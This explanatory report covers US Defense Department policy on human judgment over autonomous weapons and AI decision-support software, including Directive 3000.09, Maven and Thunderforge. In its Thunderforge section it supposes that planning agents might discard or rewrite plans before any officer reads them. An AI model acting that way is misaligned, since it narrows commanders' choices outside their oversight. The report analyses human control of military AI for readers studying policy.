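# US Defense Department policy on human judgment and AI decision support in command

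## How commanders decide, and which documents govern AI in those decisions

The United States Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department also buys and builds AI for decision support. This software informs or advises a commander and staff, for example by summarising intelligence, proposing plans or ranking targets, but does not itself apply force. Much of the judgment behind a strike takes place in a headquarters, hours or weeks before anyone arms a weapon, and it is less clear which rules govern the software that staffs use there.

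Many official texts now call the Department of Defense the "Department of War" and the Secretary of Defense the "Secretary of War". These are secondary titles under Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

### Who decides what

A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, either in a region or for a function such as cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) listed eleven, seven of them regional. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments recruit, train and equip forces, then provide them to these commands, which run the operations.

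Under federal law (section 162 of Title 10), the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to the four-star officer who heads the combatant command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer in the armed forces, advises the president and may pass orders along but has no command authority. The president can change this route because the provision begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the department.

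The president decides whether to use force and to what end. The secretary of defense turns that decision into orders and chooses which forces to send. The combatant commander decides how to carry out the mission, and subordinate commanders decide the details, often including which targets to hit. At the lowest level, a weapon's operator decides whether to fire at a given moment under the rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may shoot). Strikes with higher stakes require approval from a higher level.

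In a hypothetical case, a hostile state has put mobile anti-ship missile launchers on an island beside a narrow strait and has hit two merchant ships. The president orders the strait reopened but rules out attacks on the state's mainland. The secretary of defense gives the task to the regional combatant commander, whose staff begins to plan.

### The planning process, and where software fits

Software can inform the staff by finding, sorting or summarising facts, recommend by proposing an option or ranking several, or act by carrying out a step without a person approving it. The same product may do all three. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines military decision-support software by six functions: ingesting data, generating insights, letting users build their own displays, automating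 steps that carry out a decision, sharing a common body of knowledge, and connecting to existing systems. Most of these functions inform the staff. "Generating insights" can also include recommending, since the study's examples range from reporting which units may run short of ammunition to suggesting which unit should engage a threat. Automation falls under acting, as when software composes target assignments or execution orders and transmits them to the units concerned. Sending an order is different from firing a weapon, though the unit receiving it may be a missile crew.

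Planning starts with mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the order from above requires and forbids, what is known, and what the planners must assume. In the strait case, the tasks are to protect shipping and remove the missile threat, the mainland is off limits, and nobody is sure how many launchers there are. Software can inform this work by condensing intelligence reports and ship movements, and it can suggest readings of the problem that the staff has missed. Writers from the Marine Corps's Command and Staff College wrote in War on the Rocks that they found language models most clearly useful for this kind of divergent thinking, which widens the range of ideas before anyone narrows it, and especially in mission analysis.

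Next the staff develops courses of action, each a candidate plan for the whole mission. It might propose escorting merchant ships in convoys, destroying the launchers from the air, or landing troops to take the island. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* says that a course of action in that service must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in cost, suitable to the task and purpose, distinguishable from the alternatives, and complete. A language model that drafts such plans is recommending, and it can do so quickly. The test of distinguishability then matters because three fluent versions of the same air campaign would leave the commander with little to choose between. Even a commander who rejects every plan offered may never learn of one that the software left out.

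The staff then wargames each course of action against the enemy's likely responses. In the wargame, the convoys sail, the launchers move and fire from the far side of the island, and the escorts run low on interceptors. A simulation can inform the staff by running many such exchanges, and a model can play the enemy, though how realistically it does so depends on the assumptions behind it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army has spent several years trying out generative AI with private companies in planning events and command exercises.

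Comparison comes after the wargame. Staffs often score the options against criteria that the commander has set. Here are invented scores for the strait, where 3 is best:

| Course of action | Speed | Lasting effect | Low risk to civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoys | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Air strikes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Landing | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The convoys score highest when lasting effect counts once. If it counts double, all three options tie at 8. If it counts triple, the order reverses, with the landing at 11, the air strikes at 10 and the convoys at 9, even though the facts are the same. Software that produces such a ranking is recommending an option, and whoever chose the weights has made a good part of the decision, whether that was the commander, a staff officer or a vendor who set the defaults.

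The commander makes the choice, and may take the top-ranked option, combine two or send the staff back to do more work. In this case the commander picks the air strikes, with some escorts in the meantime, because too many people would die in a landing. The secretary or the president may also want to approve the plan for an operation this serious. Software can inform the commander and recommend options up to this point, but if it made the choice, it would be taking the commander's place.

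The last step is the order, which states what each subordinate unit must do and why. Drafting it is laborious and well suited to a language model. The model may slightly change the meaning of the decision, so a person who knows what the commander intended has to read the draft. If software also sends the order without that review, it is taking an action rather than only providing information.

### From the order to the strike

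The targeting process, not the order, determines which launcher is struck on which day. For aircraft, targeting follows the joint air tasking cycle, which needs 72 hours of lead time, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Staffs develop and nominate targets, match each to a weapon that will do the intended damage ("weaponeering"), allocate aircraft, and issue the air tasking order, which assigns the missions.

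A mobile launcher may drive away within the hour, so commanders also keep aircraft ready for targets that appear at short notice and complete the same steps in minutes. Software appeals most in these cases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using a decision-support system called Maven Smart System, did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. That comparison doesn't measure how well they chose targets. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026. Newer tools do more to recommend options. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes one built on software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

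Before a strike, someone with the authority to approve it has to judge that the target is a lawful military one, that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive relative to the military gain, and that the rules of engagement allow the strike. In the strait, software could inform that person by identifying a launcher in satellite images, and make a recommendation by pairing the launcher with the nearest aircraft. The most serious way software could act is if the weapon itself selects the launcher and attacks it with no further human step, a case to which Directive 3000.09 clearly applies.

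The earlier steps can still decide the outcome. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The report shows how a wrong entry can pass through every later approval, though it does not establish that AI made the error.

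US commanders tend to distinguish AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling the kill chain", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. Supporting it roughly means informing and recommending, while controlling it means acting. This distinction is harder to maintain when time is short, because an officer who has ten seconds to test a recommendation, rather than ten minutes, can do little more than accept or refuse it.

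### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Public debate mostly describes a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, terms that Directive 3000.09 does not use. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds them in a 1965 review of AI for NASA, which sorted control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch applied the idea to weapons in 2012. Under its definitions, a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input.

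These definitions loosely match the directive's categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapon systems and "on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous ones. Semi-autonomous systems engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the department to drop the terms, mainly because whether someone is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a set distance from the car ahead. Suppose that in the strait, the commander approves a list of thirty launchers on Monday. On Tuesday, software assigns an aircraft to each launcher as it appears and sends the order, while an officer watches and can cancel. The commander is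 in the loop for the operation as a whole, while the officer is on the loop for each strike. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of human involvement. An officer who approves sixty pairings of aircraft and launchers an hour still counts as in the loop.

Officials have not used the terms consistently either. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against drones told reporters, "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" (quoted in DiNapoli). Three years later the department's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, told a symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision (The Washington Times, 2024). In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That is wrong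 under the Human Rights Watch definition, because the directive includes a process for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch them.

Planning software is the hardest to place in the department's definitions of autonomy. Just Security finds it unclear where those definitions would put AI agents that plan, test and execute multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action. DiNapoli sees a similar regulatory gap in the use of AI to develop targets. Asking whether the software informs, recommends or acts at a given step is more useful, because that question applies to staff tools as well as missiles.

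### Which documents bind, and how firmly

Statute has the most force because it binds the president as well as the department, and only Congress can repeal it. Statute establishes the chain of command and may also come to cover AI in attack planning. The Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though NOTUS notes that the text does not define what that judgment would look like. The bill will have no force unless it becomes law, and in September 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed it as a committee's version.

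A presidential memorandum binds the executive branch only until a president decides otherwise. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a memorandum on the same subject that was less than twenty months old, as well as the earlier memorandum's "associated guidance". NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable in court.

The next level down is the directive, the department's standing policy. The secretary or deputy secretary approves it, it applies to every part of the department, including the combatant commands, and it stays in force until someone reissues or cancels it. A secretary's memorandum binds the same people and is quicker to write. Both draw on the secretary's authority, so a secretary who wants to depart from a directive can largely do it by memorandum. The directive ranks higher mainly because it lasts through changes of leadership and names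 responsible offices and procedures. Rules that start in a memorandum can also later become part of a directive. The department's five AI Ethical Principles began in a secretary's memorandum in 2020, and the 2023 directive added them to the rules for weapons.

A strategy sets aims, and an office that misses one breaks no rule unless a directive or memorandum has made the aim mandatory. Public statements have the least force. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on X that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He was describing how his command works, and his statement does not bind his successors.

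Doctrine is hard to place in this ranking, but planners use it more than the other documents. It sets out the whole planning process, from mission analysis to the order, and the U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) treats joint and service doctrine as the authoritative sources for planning. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes joint doctrine as "official advice" and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations". A commander with good reason may therefore skip or shorten a step, and a passage on AI in a doctrine manual guides commanders but does not bind them as a directive does.

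The main documents, by date:

- 21 November 2012: the department issues the first Directive 3000.09.
- 21 February 2020: a secretary's memorandum adopts the AI Ethical Principles.
- 25 January 2023: the department reissues Directive 3000.09.
- November 2023: the department publishes its data, analytics and AI adoption strategy.
- 24 October 2024: President Biden signs National Security Memorandum 25, on AI.
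- 9 January 2026: Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum calls for an "AI-first" force.
- March 2026: a memorandum from Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, reported that month, sets Maven on course for stable funding as a "program of record".
- April 2026: the department approves targeting doctrine with a larger role for AI, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, citing Bloomberg.
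- 5 June 2026: NSPM-11 replaces Memorandum 25 and orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September; no published update had come to light by early December.
- July 2026: the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports the committee's approval of the Senate provisions.

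## What Directive 3000.09 requires, and what it leaves out

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, later in the same post, approved the 2023 revision. The directive sets conditions that weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions must meet, and it requires an extra round of approval for some of them. Neither version bans any weapon, although many people have believed otherwise. Lauren Kahn, writing in Lawfare, found that misreading both inside and outside the department, and the Congressional Research Service was still correcting news reports on the point in March 2026.

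### What the human-judgment clause demands

Paragraph 1.2.a, which contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", governs how developers design weapons. The glossary does not define the phrase, which gets most of its practical meaning from the accompanying duties in the 2023 text.

Testing takes up the most space in the directive. Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must look for unanticipated behaviour and test again when the system changes after its first operational trials. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Section 3 requires rigorous tests of any AI in a weapon, but other offices write the detailed methods. Only in that sense is NOTUS right that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols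 for AI.

These tests are meant to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target to an acceptable level, not to zero. The glossary adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. These limits tie the weapon's behaviour to conditions a person has assessed. A commander who sends a munition to search one valley for twenty minutes can judge who is likely to be there, but that judgment is of little use if the munition is still searching an hour later over the next town.

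The directive also requires that trained operators can readily understand the weapon's controls, see which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must have lawyers review each weapon they buy or modify, with particular attention to the law of war. Anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of the weapon must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

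The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), someone must study the conditions where the weapon will be used and decide to launch it. That person must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but human judgment can end at launch, and the weapon may then operate on its own.

### The senior review

Most autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group of officials from across the department supports them.

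Formal development starts fairly late, at an acquisition stage called Milestone B in major programmes and after the preliminary design review in others, so a laboratory can do a good deal of research before it needs permission. "Fielding" is broader, covering any operational use, including that of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps to the limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated that the controls, doctrine and training let people exercise judgment, and that they can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A full legal review must also be complete. If the service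 later changes the algorithms, missions, environments or targets so much that the weapon falls outside the original approval, the process starts again.

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapon systems that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous systems that defend a base with personnel, or a platform with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
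- operator-supervised autonomous systems that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
- autonomous systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example some kinds of electronic jamming.

An exempt weapon does not need review by the three officials, but the rest of the directive still applies, including paragraph 1.2.a and the rules on testing, training and legal review. Combatant commanders must also keep the weapon within the exempt use unless they obtain specific approval.

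In cases of "urgent military need", the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary to waive them. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow the legal review to be waived, but the 2023 version dropped that restriction. The change may have little practical effect, because a separate part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, requires the services to review weapons for legality. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law passed for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Defense Department to notify Congress of any waiver.

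### What changed in 2023, and why officials called it a clarification

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, described the revision to reporters as an effort at "clarifying the language" (Breaking Defense, *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023). He called it "not a major policy change". Part of the reason for the update was administrative. Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. In a department news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) also wrote that the directive's core was unchanged.

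"Clarification" is a fair description of the changes to the review process. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the old text required a review for certain systems but "didn't explain how to do the process". Developers did not know whom to approach. The new text names the office that receives requests and includes a flow chart showing which weapons need a review.

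Other edits changed the substance. The 2012 version limited attacks only in time, and the 2023 version added a geographic limit. It also widened the exemptions from senior review, which now cover supervised defensive weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that defend a base from another location while connected to it over a network.

The 2012 directive required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that it would not start selecting targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 version drops this as a separate rule. A drone built to switch to autonomous attack when its link fails would presumably count as having an autonomous mode, and so would need senior review unless another exemption applied. But readers now have to infer this from the definitions, because the text no longer explicitly excludes that fallback from the exemption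 for semi-autonomous weapons.

The 2023 directive changed the treatment of human targets less than its wording suggests. The 2012 version exempted supervised defences from senior review, but not for "selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 exemption covers only materiel targets. Under either version, the department could approve an autonomous weapon that selects people, but only through senior review.

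The 2023 version also added the department's five AI Ethical Principles. Personnel must use judgment and care and remain responsible for AI ("responsible"), and take steps to minimise unintended bias ("equitable"). They must understand how the technology works, aided by auditable methods and data ("traceable"). AI must have well-defined uses and be tested for them ("reliable"), and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways ("governable"). Writing in Lawfare, Kahn credits the revision with separating AI from autonomy, which the 2012 text did not do. The distinction is useful because a gun that fires whenever its radar detects a fast incoming object can be autonomous without machine learning, while a missile with an AI seeker can be semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target.

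### Four cases at the edge of the directive

A munition that flies over a battlefield and attacks any tank of one model is an autonomous weapon system, even though the operator chose the model. Under the 2023 glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but "a particular model of tank or aircraft" is not. The munition therefore selects its own targets. No exemption applies, so it needs both senior reviews.

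The 2012 glossary did not define "specific target group", so a developer could argue that one model of tank was such a group. On this point, the revision clarified the policy and made it stricter. A munition that seeks that model could count as semi-autonomous if the operator chose one formation and used tactics likely to leave only those tanks in view when the seeker switched on. If the design also let the munition attack any tank of that model, it would still need senior review.

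A ship's missile defence, by contrast, needs no senior review if it fires interceptors by itself at a salvo detected by radar while a sailor who can stop it watches. It is also an autonomous weapon system, since it selects and engages targets without further input. But it meets every condition of the exemption for defending crewed platforms, because it is supervised, there are people on board, the attack leaves little time, and the targets are missiles. It would need the review if the crew could not stop it, or if a commander used it to hunt enemy ships far away. The 2012 text required the review for the same defence on an uncrewed vessel, but the 2023 text does not.

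In the third case, software scans drone video, marks vehicles that look like missile launchers and ranks them. An officer selects one and a missile flies to it. The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" as a function that a semi-autonomous weapon system may perform if the operator keeps control over the choice of target. If the software is part of the weapon system, the human-judgment clause and the testing rules apply, but the senior review does not.

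However, much targeting software, such as Maven, runs in a headquarters and serves many weapons at once. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" (paragraph 1.1.b.(7)) and leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's dictionary of military terms. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for treating the AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. It says this would require a new definition, which suggests that the current one does not clearly cover such software.

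In 2012 the directive's glossary defined "target selection" as the "determination" that forces were to engage a target. Since 2023 it has defined the term as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Under the newer definition, software that lists thirty launchers for attack has arguably already identified them, and the officer who accepts the list may be adding little. The directive requires an operator to make the selection but sets no minimum for how much the operator must check.

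The last case is a program that drafts a campaign plan, the kind of work for which the department has been developing Thunderforge. The directive does not apply to this program because it applies no force and is not a weapon system. Contrary to some secondary accounts, the 2023 revision did not extend the human-judgment clause to decision-support software. The 2012 version applied to weapon systems and did not mention other systems, and the 2023 version added the express exclusion in paragraph 1.1.b.(7). The revision also added AI principles, but the directive applies them only to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

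The directive can still affect how such a plan is carried out. If the program proposes sending the tank-hunting munition into a certain valley, the commander who gives the order is directing the use of an autonomous weapon and must do so with appropriate care and within the law. The munition must also have passed its reviews. The directive does not require anyone to test the program or to train the staff in its weaknesses.

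So far, large language models seem to be used mostly in ways the directive doesn't cover. The department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (updated April 2026).

### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is, or who determines it. The group also read the change from "shall" to "will" in the central clause as weakening the commitment. An unnamed Pentagon official told a civil-society briefing that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide. The 2012 text partly supports that account, because it already used "will" for the testing duties.

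The government had already answered the main objection in an August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction in autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service quotes the paper's position that "appropriate" is "a flexible term" because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, domain, type of warfare and operational context, and even between functions of the same weapon.

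The ship and the tank munition show why a single required level of human judgment would be hard to write. If a person had to approve each interceptor, a ship's crew could be left defenceless against a salvo. Requiring only an operator who can stop the weapon would give poor protection to civilians on a road where a munition is looking for tanks. The directive's flexible wording accommodates both cases, but it also means that two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon and both claim to have followed the directive.

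The directive partly specifies who decides how much human judgment is enough. Three named officials judge the weapons that go to senior review, the services judge the exempt ones as they develop them, and commanders and operators decide how to use the weapons. The directive sets a process for deciding what counts as enough, but no threshold. The officials must verify that a design allows appropriate levels of judgment, but they have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means.

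A published record of decisions could have filled that gap, as court rulings do for a vague statute. But the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or about particular weapons under review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 entitles Congress to more, requiring an annual report to its defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

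Other governments' terms are not much more precise. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. "Control" suggests that a person continues to control the weapon after launch, whereas "judgment" can end once someone has launched it. But in British doctrine, meaningful human control is to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", which repeats the word "appropriate" that Human Rights Watch found unclear. NATO's principles also use the word, in the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

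### The 2026 order to update the directive

NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, required the department to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year after that. The White House said the annual reviews were needed because AI capabilities change quickly. The new text had to make the department adopt AI deliberately, with systems that "respect the chain of command", and fit the memorandum's wider policy of faster adoption. The order did not mention the human-judgment clause, the exemptions or the senior review. It referred to "AI systems" and not only to weapons, so it allowed a broader directive but did not require one.

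A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Secretary Hegseth to question the pace of the revision. He worried mainly that haste would weaken testing and review, and that badly tested weapons would then kill US troops, allies or civilians in countries that host US forces. He also argued that a host country might respond to such an accident by withdrawing US rights to bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating the weapon.

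In the letter, Gallego also asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from weapons and from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He asked what capacity the department had assigned to deal with civilian harm from both kinds of system, and requested answers by 26 June. The 2023 text does not cover targeting tools that are not part of a weapon system, so the department could fully answer his first question for such tools only if the update widened the directive's scope or another policy covered them.

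Outside writers disagreed about what an update should change. CSIS wanted the definition to cover the software behind a strike. Just Security argued for updating the existing definitions without an overhaul. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* expressed more confidence in building human control into the systems than in definitions.

A law from fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, but does not require a public announcement. No reissued text had become public by early December.

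## AI decision support: the 2023 strategy, CJADC2 and Thunderforge

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so the department's plans for AI in headquarters appear in its strategies and in the programmes it funds. In November 2023 the department released the central strategy of the Biden years, the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage".

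### The 2023 strategy and its successor

In the strategy, decision advantage means that leaders make better decisions faster, in offices as well as in combat. It consists of five outcomes: a superior understanding of the battlespace; force planning that adapts to events; fast, precise and resilient kill chains; supply and maintenance that can withstand disruption; and efficient business operations. Planning software serves mainly the second and targeting software the third. A staff can easily make faster decisions without making better ones, or the reverse.

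The strategy arranges the department's needs as a pyramid, with good data at the base, analytics and metrics in the middle, and responsible AI at the top. Data come first because the other levels depend on them. If the recorded positions of missile launchers are a day old, a model that ranks the launchers will be ranking places they have left. Under the strategy, the organisations that produce data keep them, but are expected to follow common standards so that other parts of the department can find, understand and trust the data.

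The Defense Department set up "AI Battle Labs" at European Command (EUCOM) and Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM) to collect data from those theatres, on subjects from logistics to cyber operations, and build tools with it. According to DoD News' *DoD to establish AI Battle Labs in EUCOM, INDOPACOM*, Stuart Wagner, the Air Force official in charge of the labs, said that a tool developed on operational data still took months or years to reach a theatre. He blamed slow procedures, such as deciding how to classify data and authorising software to run, and wanted to cut the delay by a factor of 100.

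For responsible AI, the strategy relies on the five AI Ethical Principles and the department's existing guidance. It does not set a minimum accuracy for planning tools or require a person to approve their output at any step.

Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 has since replaced the 2023 document as the department's working AI strategy. It puts speed of adoption first. One of its priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the kill chain. The older strategy still helps explain the programmes that began under it, including Thunderforge.

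### CJADC2 and Maven

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the department's effort to connect sensors, data and headquarters across the US services and allies. Officials summarise it as "sense, make sense, act", and decision support belongs mostly to the middle step. In the strait case, suppose a satellite photographs a launcher leaving a tunnel (sense). Software compares the image with other intelligence, finds that a destroyer and an allied aircraft are both in range, and shows the staff what each could do (make sense). The commander picks the aircraft, and the order reaches its crew over a network that both countries can use (act).

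The services and several defence agencies have been building their own, "hopefully compatible" pieces of CJADC2, as Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* puts it, with the department's chief digital and AI officer coordinating them. The Air Force's piece, for example, is the DAF Battle Network.

In February 2024 Deputy Secretary Hicks announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was ready. In software development, the term means a first usable version with much still to add. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had no overall framework to guide its CJADC2 investments and track progress, and no systematic way to share lessons from experiments. Without such a framework, it is hard to know how much of the planned network the 2024 announcement covered.

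Maven is the most widely used part. It began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows data from many sources on one screen and supports targeting. In May 2024, a five-year contract extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

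Maven is now used for much more than targeting. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. A rule written for "targeting software" would therefore cover only part of what Maven does, while a rule for the whole platform would also cover budget work.

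The models inside such a platform can also change while the platform stays. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). As of September, the department expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A replacement model can make different mistakes, so staff who have learned where the old one goes wrong would have to learn again.

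### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is for planning campaigns, which is slower work than helping staffs see the battlefield and strike targets, as Maven mostly does. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), an office that brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for proposals in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it had chosen Scale AI, a San Francisco company, to lead the prototype. DIU did not disclose the contract's value, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*.

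Scale AI supplies the agents and some of the language models. Microsoft supplies other language models, and the defence company Anduril supplies Lattice, a platform that combines and shares data from drones and other sensors. Perez reported for the news site MeriTalk that Scale AI also contributes expertise in testing generative AI. Scale AI, the lead builder, therefore has a part in evaluating the product.

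INDOPACOM and EUCOM were to receive Thunderforge first, for three kinds of planning that DIU called "mission-critical". The first is campaign development, which means designing a series of operations that together reach a goal. In the strait, that could mean running convoys first and starting air strikes once enough aircraft have arrived. The second is theatre-wide resource allocation. Planners would have to weigh the convoys' need for interceptors against the defence of bases elsewhere in the region. The third is strategic assessment, or judging whether the campaign is working. Counting destroyed launchers would not be enough if shipowners still refused to use the strait.

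DIU's solicitation called planning slow and laborious and asked for tools to speed it up "while maintaining rigor and human judgment" (DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*). Doug Beck, then DIU's director, spoke of helping the force plan and adapt "at machine speed" (quoted in Executive Gov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use*). Planning can speed up while maintaining rigor and human judgment only if the tools shorten the gathering and drafting, not the time officers spend thinking about the plan.

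### One plan, from data to the commander's choice

DIU and Scale AI have described Thunderforge's functions but not its inner workings. The strait case shows where the public description runs out.

The staff first needs data on ship readiness, likely launcher positions, ammunition stocks, ports and fuel. The solicitation called for software that can take in large volumes of such data, summarise it and find patterns. DIU and Scale AI told Breaking Defense that Thunderforge would handle classified information at several levels. The reporter inferred from other military experiments, not from the announcement, that the language models would extract key details from written reports. The inference is reasonable because older forms of AI are bad at that task.

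Next the software drafts plans. DIU wanted it to draft operations plans, concept plans (outlines that a staff can later expand) and operations orders, so it might draft the convoy, air-strike and landing options. DIU has not said how the agents divide this work, or whether the planners or the software decide how many options to develop.

The agents then test the drafts. According to the contract announcement that Perez quotes, they "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". For example, an agent could run the convoy plan against launchers that keep moving, find that the escorts run out of interceptors on the fourth day, and add a supply ship. If the agents do this on their own, they may discard or rewrite plans before any officer has read them. This is an inference from the word "refine", and DIU may have built in a pause for review.

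After the wargame, the software compares the options. The solicitation called for an analysis of each option's advantages, disadvantages and risks. It is not publicly known whether Thunderforge also produces a single score or ranking. If it does, the weights used to produce it matter as much as those in the scoring table for the strait.

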